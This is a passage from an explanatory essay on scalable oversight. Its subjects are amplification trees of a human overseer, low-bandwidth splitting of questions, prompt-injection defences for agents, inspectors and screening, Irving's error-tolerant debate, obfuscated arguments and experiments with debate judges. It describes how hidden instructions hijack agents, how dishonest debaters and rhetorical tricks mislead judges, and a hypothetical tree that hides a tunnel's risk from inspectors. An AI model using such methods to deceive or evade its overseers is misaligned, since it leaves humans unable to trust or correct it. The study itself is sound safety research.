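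Hugh also could not answer all the test questions himself, since 10⁸ questions at 30 seconds each would take him about 400 years of full-time work. The project would have to test a model of him or divide the questions among other people, and either may have different weaknesses from his.

Limiting the copies to a fixed set of 10⁸ questions would solve part of this problem, because the project could check every one. Even a tree with 10¹² nodes would then contain only checked questions, many of them repeated. Random testing can't give the same assurance, because a question with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never coming up in 10⁸ draws. Being able to check every input is probably the best reason to want a low-bandwidth overseer.

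### What Hugh loses

A Hugh who can receive only 10⁸ different inputs is no longer much like a person. As Saunders pointed out, the project could record his answer to every input and replace him with a lookup table. Any doubts about whether a vast number of lookup tables could plan a city's transit therefore apply equally to a tree of low-bandwidth Hughs.

A tree of lookup tables could still run any computer program, with each copy carrying out one small step, but Hugh's judgment would then contribute very little. The quality of the transit plan would depend on the program the copies ran, and somebody would have to write that program.

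The tree would also lose knowledge that people can use but can't explain. Someone who speaks French and English can translate a sentence without being able to say how, because he can use much of what he knows only by reading the sentence. If each copy sees only one word, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the tree might retain no knowledge of French and would have to consult a dictionary. He was willing to work with an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common questions, provided that enough copies of this overseer could still learn from the outside world, for example by consulting human translators.

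A tree might recover some of its lost abilities in another form. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about a picture in front of a judge who couldn't see it. A debater who says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears must defend simpler and simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to recognize the picture. However, the debaters knew which ears and lines to mention because they could see the whole picture, which no copy in a low-bandwidth tree can do.

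Judgments about values are harder to replace. A high-bandwidth Hugh can judge a summary of the transit decision by common sense, without a theory of fairness. A low-bandwidth tree needs instructions for reaching such judgments in small steps. Saunders concluded that people would have to work out a precise account of corrigibility and a method for settling philosophical questions before they could use the tree. The AI would no longer learn to reason by watching people, because people would have to make their reasoning explicit first. Christiano was less troubled by this. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance that it would rely on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and that otherwise it would rely on a messier one learned from humans.

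### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who came up with the translation example, argued that splitting could damage corrigibility in the same way. To help someone, you have to understand what they mean, know something about them, and sense when to check with them. People can't fully explain how they do this, and they may only be able to do it when they see the whole request. A tree of low-bandwidth Hughs would therefore take instructions too literally. If the city asked for "the cheapest safe route", the copies might all miss that "safe" could refer to the passengers or to the houses above the tunnel.

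The tree could try to learn these skills from people outside it, but Wei Dai thought this would only move the problem to them. A large piece of text might corrupt an outside expert, and with only a small piece, the expert couldn't use most of what they knew.

Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning couldn't reliably notice ambiguities, but he thought it only needed to avoid working against the user and to become more competent as the tree grows, including at noticing ambiguities. He also thought that people who see only small inputs can still contribute much more than a hand-written program. When he practised splitting up tasks that seemed indivisible, he found it very hard to get stuck.

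Wei Dai replied that a tree might have to learn something harder than the task. Translating in small steps would require linguistics, and in 2018 machine learning could produce translations but couldn't do linguistics. Today's language models can discuss grammar in detail, so this example is weaker now. He also gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule, which an ordinary model can learn to do from measurements, while a tree might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano answered that the tree would sometimes have to use a rule that works for no visible reason, and then find a separate argument that the rule is safe.

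In a note he later added to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. One possible reason is that Hugh may lose a skill, such as translation, when he reads less than a sentence at a time. The tree would then have to either give up the skill or show him whole sentences, which may be long enough to carry an attack.

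Interest in the idea also seems to have faded. A reader who searched LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found only one passing reference from the previous three years. Another alignment researcher thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to compete with other AI systems, and preferred to filter out strange inputs.

### AI agents that decide without reading

Designers of AI agents have begun to use a similar defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divided an agent into two parts. One part reads the untrusted text but can't choose any actions. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the other part, which chooses the actions without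 seeing the text.

Their shopping agent, for example, turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. They also built an agent that scheduled meetings and one that fixed software bugs. Hidden instructions never succeeded against any of the three agents.

A stricter version would give the deciding part only unopened pointers. This would be secure, but the agent that fixes bugs would have to guess what was wrong with the software. It can do useful work if it gets a file name, a line number and the type of bug. A low-bandwidth Hugh would need a similar compromise, because he can't make good decisions about a tunnel if he never learns anything about it.

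The defence protects against hijacking but not against being misled. Jacob and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that give an agent false information, and a fake review can still earn a score of 10. A dishonest contractor could win a good score for his bid even though the Hugh who makes the decision never reads it. A malicious text might take over the copy of Hugh who reads the bid, and though that copy couldn't pass the text on, he could choose the wrong score.

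In a related design, CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside text. The text can then supply values to the program but can't change its steps. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers had applied such designs only in simple settings, where an agent has a few well-defined actions with effects known in advance. In a tree that works on open-ended questions, by contrast, one answer often determines which question should come next.

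### Harmless pieces that add up

Even if every piece is safe, the combination may not be. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from ARC, a research organization that Christiano founded, gives an example about neural networks. A single artificial neuron can't plan to deceive anyone, but checking a network one neuron at a time can't rule out deception by the whole network, because deception would depend on how the neurons interact.

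A harmful message could build up in one copy's memory, because Christiano's design lets a copy in the tree receive follow-up messages and remember the earlier ones. If each message comes from a set of 10⁸, ten messages could form 10⁸⁰ different conversations, far more than the 10³⁰ questions that worried him. The limit would therefore have to cover everything a copy reads before finishing, including other copies' replies.

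Sending each piece to a fresh copy avoids this build-up unless a parent then reads all the answers together, as with the contractor's cost-sharing formula. The contractor would have to leave most of the answers behind pointers and learn only a little about each. Jacob and colleagues take a similar precaution by limiting how many values one part of their agent can send to the other, because a long list of numbers could encode a message.

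The tree could also act on a harmful argument that no copy had read in full. The copies might divide it into steps, approve each step and send up an instruction to sabotage the tunnel, even though each had answered only a small, harmless question. An attacker would need an argument that passed all these abstract checks, or a flaw in the way the copies combine their answers. Either would probably be much harder to find than a text that fools one reader. But Hugh couldn't prevent the sabotage by being careful, since he would never see what the tree was about to do.

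Christiano gave an example that involves no attacker. The copies ask two innocent-sounding questions, first "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Suppose they answer the first by saying that the city wants a cheap tunnel, when it also cares about the houses above. Other copies then look for the plan that best achieves a cheap tunnel. That plan might involve hiding the risk to the houses from the city's inspectors, who would otherwise insist on a more expensive route.

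Christiano's remedy is to ask what the tree should do given that a cheap tunnel is its best guess about what the city wants. This wording gives the copies a reason to check with the city. However, Wei Dai and Saunders both misunderstood the example when they first read it, even though they had the whole explanation. A low-bandwidth Hugh would have to avoid the same mistake while reading only a few words at a time.

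Ought suggests letting a copy request a record of the entire tree, which other copies could then inspect, for example by asking whether any part of the tree had searched through more than a million options. This could catch a dangerous pattern that somebody had thought to look for. But a copy might have to read the combined argument himself to catch an unexpected one, and then splitting the question would no longer protect him.

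## Rules, screening and protocols that tolerate human error

Splitting questions into tiny pieces protects Hugh, but it takes away much of the judgment that made him worth copying. Other defences let him read whole questions. The project can tell him which questions to refuse, or have somebody else check what he reads. It can also accept that he will sometimes be wrong and use a form of debate in which a few wrong answers can't decide the outcome.

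### Rules and refusals

Udell's main safeguard is a rulebook. Hugh receives a set of rules before he answers any training questions, and the model that imitates him should learn to follow them too. One rule might forbid open-ended computer searches. Another might tell him to reply that he can't safely answer whenever a question concerns politics or decision theory. In Udell's notation, the tree without rules learns a function from questions to answers, f: Q → A, while the tree with rules learns

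f′: Q → A*,

where A* contains every answer in A plus one extra reply that declines the question. Because f′ gives this reply to many questions that f would have tried to answer, the tree becomes safer but less capable.

The rules don't have to name every danger in advance. A ban on questions about extortion would also cover threats nobody has thought of yet. But if one in a thousand of those questions is harmful, such a broad ban blocks 999 harmless questions for each harmful one. A parent can work around a missing answer more easily than a false one, but if copies refuse 1% of questions at random and each report needs 100 answers, about 63% of reports will be missing at least one.

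Hugh could also decline to answer whenever he feels unsure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates between AI models about unfamiliar science and technology, then chose between two statements. They were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of their answers met that threshold. A rule that accepted only those answers would leave almost three quarters of the questions unanswered, and a quarter of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

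A commenter on Udell's essay doubted that a model would learn the rules correctly. Hugh may follow them throughout training and never meet a question that gives him a strong reason to break them. The training data then doesn't show what the model should do when it meets one, so some models might keep to the rules and others might not. It isn't clear which would be better, since any fixed set of rules will sometimes be wrong. If Hugh found that the tunnel contract was a cover for fraud, most people would want him to mention it, even if a rule told him to keep out of politics.

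Rules also restrict what Hugh does without changing what he wants. In the commenter's earlier example, Hugh believed that writing "42" would save the world. If the project forbids that answer, he will probably look for a permitted sentence that conveys the number. Udell accepted part of this criticism. He had come to think that the whole scheme depends on the project already having powerful tools for checking what a model has learned.

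Wei Dai objected to the ban on politics. Much of moral and social progress is political, so a tree that refused such questions would speed up technology without helping people work out how to use it. Udell agreed, but he thinks people reason so badly about politics that it's better to wait. The tree would first help build a second, more carefully designed AI, which could then help with politics. Waiting may be hard, because even the transit study has to decide political questions, such as who pays for the tunnel and whose homes are cleared for it. A strict ban would stop Hugh from making the value judgments that were the reason for having a human in the tree.

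### Who protects the inspector?

Christiano has suggested having a second set of copies read the transcripts of the first set's work. If one of these inspectors sees signs that a copy has turned against the task, the tree discards that copy's answer. This roughly doubles the amount of work the tree requires.

The inspector may have to read the same text that broke the copy he is inspecting. If he is also Hugh, it will probably break him too. The project can limit the damage by letting him reply only "keep" or "discard". A hijacked inspector could then let a false report through but couldn't add lies of his own. Alternatively, he could read only the copy's conclusions, without the text that led to them. He might notice that a cautious engineer had recommended the riskiest route, but he couldn't tell whether the engineer had been tricked or had found a good reason.

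Even a low false alarm rate also produces many false alarms in a big tree. Suppose one question in a million is harmful, and inspectors catch 99% of the harmful questions but also reject 1% of the harmless ones. In a tree with 1.1 billion nodes, they would miss about 11 of the 1,100 harmful questions and reject 11 million harmless ones. Only about one rejection in 10,000 would be correct, so anyone who reviewed the rejections would soon get used to finding nothing wrong. UK AISI lists this as a problem for people who audit AI systems, because it is hard to stay attentive to material that is nearly all fine.

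Saunders suggested using debate to screen questions before Hugh reads them. Two AI assistants would argue about whether a question was too manipulative to look at, and a human judge could decide without seeing it. However, as the commenter on Udell's essay pointed out, a debater wins by convincing the judge, whatever method it uses. A debater trying to get a harmful question through could manipulate the judge directly, and the project would then need something to screen the debate.

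An inspector might also look for the wrong thing. Charlie Steiner argued that the strongest self-reinforcing patterns of thought repair themselves. If one copy passes on a slightly garbled version of an idea, ordinary human habits lead the next copy to restore it. A bizarre string of symbols would stop working after a few small errors, so Steiner expected the ideas that spread best to look like exaggerated versions of normal human thinking. Overconfidence in a favourite theory is a possible example. An inspector watching for strange messages could miss it, because he would only see a copy of himself arguing enthusiastically.

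### Can software recognize manipulation?

Software could do the first round of screening, so that no human has to read anything dangerous. Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about how well this might work while discussing how people could protect themselves from AI-written messages. Christiano thought recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so if an attacker can predict that a message will lead Hugh into a mistake, equally capable software on Hugh's side can predict it too and warn him.

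Wei Dai was more worried about messages that look like ordinary conversation. An AI could discuss ethics naturally with Hugh while steering him towards a chosen conclusion. If the conclusion is false but neither Hugh nor his software knows how to refute it, the software can't show him a specific error.

For example, suppose a contractor's AI writes a thousand paragraphs in favour of the tunnel, any of which an honest engineer might have written, and sends the one most likely to persuade Hugh. The screening software can predict that this paragraph will make him favour the tunnel, but a sound argument for the tunnel would have the same effect, and the software has no access to the 999 paragraphs that the contractor threw away. Christiano recognized this difficulty, but expected the software to detect after a few messages that Hugh's mistakes kept pushing him in the same direction. That would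 help someone who keeps hearing from the same sender, but not a copy of Hugh who reads one message and stops, unless the software compares messages across the whole tree.

Wei Dai considered a filter that models what each person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. But people change their minds, and if the filter flags every unexpected opinion as a possible attack, they will hesitate to share new ideas, and what they can discuss will depend on what the filter's model predicts. This would be a serious defect in a tree, whose purpose is to reach conclusions that Hugh wouldn't have reached alone.

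### Letting an opponent change the answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a form of debate that might give the right result even when the human is sometimes wrong and nobody knows when. He treats the human as an oracle H, meaning something the debaters can put questions to but can't look inside. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a statement to the judge. The other, Bob, tries to refute it. The debate works like this:

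1. The project chooses a distribution µ, which gives every question a weight. The weights add up to one.
2. It assumes that H is wrong on questions with a total weight of at most ε.
3. Bob picks a set of questions. If R(x) = 1 means that question x is in his set, then the probability that R(x) = 1, for a question x drawn from µ, can't be more than ε.
4. When the debate puts one of these questions to H, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.
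5. Alice wins only if her argument still works after Bob's changes.

Suppose Alice says the ground under the river can support the tunnel. She asks Hugh whether rock samples show solid ground, whether sonar readings agree, and whether an older tunnel nearby has stayed stable. He answers yes each time. If ε is 1%, the result depends on how much weight µ gives to each question and on how Alice uses the answers.

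| Weight of each question | Answers Bob can change | If Alice needs all three | If any two are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| 1% | One | Alice loses | Alice wins |
| 0.5% | Two | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| 0.1% | All three | Alice loses | Alice loses |

Bob has this power so that he can correct Hugh's mistakes. If the ground is actually soft but Hugh said yes because he trusted a false survey, Bob can change those answers to no. The assumption about ε guarantees that he can correct every wrong answer, so a false statement loses if the debate would have rejected it with an error-free human. This holds whether Hugh was misled, impaired or hijacked, provided the harm doesn't spread beyond the answers that Bob can change.

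But the rules can't require Bob to tell the truth, because a judge who could tell corrections from lies wouldn't need the protocol. Bob can therefore defeat many true statements too. A true statement wins only if its argument survives both Hugh's actual mistakes and whatever Bob does. In the worst case, the argument has to withstand wrong answers with a total weight of 2ε.

### Which questions, and how many errors?

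Real questions have far less weight than those in the table. If µ covers everything people ordinarily ask, a question about one river might have a weight of one in a billion. With ε at 1%, Bob could change 10 million answers, and Alice would need more than 20 million supporting answers to be sure of keeping a majority.

Wei Dai made a similar objection using computer programs. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that always knows whether a program will eventually stop, which no general method can determine. Alice says that a certain program stops, but she can't prove it without the oracle. Very few of all possible programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can change the oracle's answers about all of them and stay within his limit. Alice then loses even though the oracle itself never made a mistake. Wei Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy applied to human questions, and the objection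 assumes that Bob chooses which answers to change after he learns what the debate is about.

The project could instead measure ε against the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters send to Hugh. Questions about the river would then have more weight, and Bob couldn't change them all. But the project would have to assume that Hugh answers 99% of these questions correctly, even though the debaters may have learned to choose them because he gets them wrong. That assumption is easier to believe under the natural distribution, but the natural distribution gives Bob so much power that Alice can hardly prove anything.

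Choosing ε is also hard, because many questions have no known answer. Irving suggested comparing Hugh's answers with a larger team's where possible, or setting ε by trial and error. The project would raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how many errors the system can guard against while still making useful progress, but not how many Hugh makes. If the system can tolerate errors on 2% of questions and he is wrong on 5%, the guarantee fails without anyone knowing.

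Questions with expert-checked answers could give a partial measurement of the human's error rate, but even experts can't settle every case. When Recchia and colleagues assembled their medical set, annotators marked only 222 of 319 items as reliable enough to use. The rest are presumably harder to judge, so leaving them out may make the error rate look too low.

Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under pressure from a flatterer, and some of these causes push their answers in a predictable direction. If the project measured ε on a rested, calm Hugh, that value wouldn't apply to copies who had just read about a tunnel fire.

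### A frozen copy of the opponent

Bob's set may contain too many questions to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever the judge needs to know whether a question is in Bob's set, he asks Cliff, who is then reset so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. The judge can check Cliff by drawing questions from the distribution µ. If the limit is 1% and Cliff rejects 200 out of 10,000 questions, Cliff has broken it. After the check, Alice and Bob debate as before, and Bob can change an answer only if Cliff rejects the question.

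This is a version of cross-examination, a method from earlier debate research. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters used ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. The copy didn't know which part of the argument was in dispute, so it couldn't adjust its answer to fit.

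Cliff has a harder job, because he needs a sensible policy about every question before the debate begins. Irving considered letting him decide as the debate goes along, but didn't know how to divide the 1% limit when the same questions might come up in different branches of the argument. Cross-examination is also hard to test on people, because nobody can save a copy of a human debater.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

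Debate can fail even if the human answers every question correctly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may solve a problem with a short calculation that people can't follow, while a version they could follow would be too long to write out. The debaters therefore break the long version into parts and examine only the parts they disagree about. This works if the honest debater can find the false part.

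Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't identify which step of a dishonest argument is wrong. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that RSA-2048 is prime picks a number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and no factor between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could always say which, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, which is extremely hard. It can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

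A judge might learn to distrust arguments of this type, so the number itself isn't a serious threat. Barnes and Christiano were more worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It assumes the claim and repeats the process. After many rounds, it has probably assumed enough false claims to support a wrong answer, but neither debater knows which claims are false.

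A judge can't easily tell such an argument from an honest one. If it has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and he checks ten at random, he has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. An honest argument of the same length would also pass. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to check, or that would still hold if several steps were wrong. They expected this to limit amplification as well as debate. In a tree, a parent could receive a long, flawed report on the tunnel, send a few of its steps to other copies, and get only honest, correct replies.

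*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the honest debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the example with RSA-2048, Bob might give each claim a 50% chance. Alice needs both claims to be true, so she loses unless she can show that one estimate is too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably pick the right estimate to challenge, and a flaw that neither side can find no longer helps her argument.

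The solution makes honest arguments harder to defend. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right instead of 100%. Such a small error is very hard to expose, but if the judge treats the steps as independent, their combined probability is only 37%. Alice needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates are slightly off. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states that the guarantee covers only problems that people can break into sufficiently stable parts, and many important problems may not break down this way.

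Prover-estimator debate also doesn't correct a human who is systematically wrong. Irving's protocol addresses that problem, but he was unsure how to combine it with limits on the debaters' computing power. UK AISI's agenda said nobody had tested prover-estimator debate in practice and suggested trying it with people.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments in 2026 tested simpler debates, in which people read the whole exchange and picked a winner. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them,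 whether or not that side was right.

Only 30% of the judges correctly said which side had used a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it, or they may have called the argument biased because they already disagreed with it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it didn't. However, the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference may be due to some stories being easier to solve.

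The effect of an 8.6-point shift depends on how many copies of Hugh would normally be right. Suppose the copies varied as much as these judges did. If 80% would normally be right, about 71% would still be right after the trick, and a majority vote would still give the correct answer. If 55% would normally be right, the trick would reduce that to about 46%, leaving the correct answer in the minority. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so ordinary bad arguments may have less effect. But people chose the tricks the debaters used, and training might produce more effective ones.

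Carro and colleagues found more encouraging results. By design, their judges started out mistaken about half the time. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while questioning a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. This is good evidence that people can correct themselves when they hear both sides, but weaker evidence about amplification trees, which need answers that are right far more than 58% of the time.

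Other work suggests the judge remains a weak point. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate can make AI models less likely to earn high scores by cheating, but lists making judges harder to exploit as future work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games. Debate did best when the games were compared at the same gap in ability between overseer and overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

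### A team in place of Hugh

The project could replace Hugh with several people who have different training and backgrounds. The model would then learn to imitate the team's decisions, giving each node some of the variety that copies of one man lack. A text that exploited one of Hugh's fears would have to get past colleagues who didn't share it.

A majority vote would still leave some errors. Suppose each of five people is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If a quarter of each person's errors come from questions that all five get wrong, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, and adding more people who share those errors cannot bring the rate below 5%.

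Professional training won't remove all of these shared errors. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained judges were swayed by irrelevant numbers they had seen first, let knowledge of the outcome affect their verdicts, and made statistical mistakes. Members of any team will also share the limits of human attention and the assumptions of their time. Most physicists on a nineteenth-century team would have believed in the aether, even if the team had drawn them from every country in Europe. Team members who all read the same briefing will also share its mistakes.

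How the team reaches a decision also matters. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% afterwards. Some people also discussed the debates in small groups, but their individual accuracy barely changed, from 63% before the discussion to 62% after. Team members should therefore probably write down their answers before they talk. Weighting by confidence is also risky, because someone who has just read a convincing but false report may be the most confident member of the team.

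Experiments with AI judges suggest that discussion among copies could make their judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some of them to start from a false belief. When judges with the correct belief were in the minority, they gave it up 16.5% of the time. When judges with the false belief were in the minority, they switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the correct answer than to abandon it. The experiment can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personalities.

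Mixing models doesn't always make judges' errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges made the same errors. Even in the more varied of two groups of single-model juries, the correlation was about 0.7. By the formula for correlated votes, a jury of such judges is equivalent to at most about 1.4 independent ones, however large it is. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

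A human team might be more varied than these models, but every node in the tree would be a copy of the same team, with the same members, briefing and habits of discussion. The project could train models of several separate teams and send important questions to more than one. It would have to recruit each team independently and keep the teams from reading each other's reports, or they would soon make the same mistakes.
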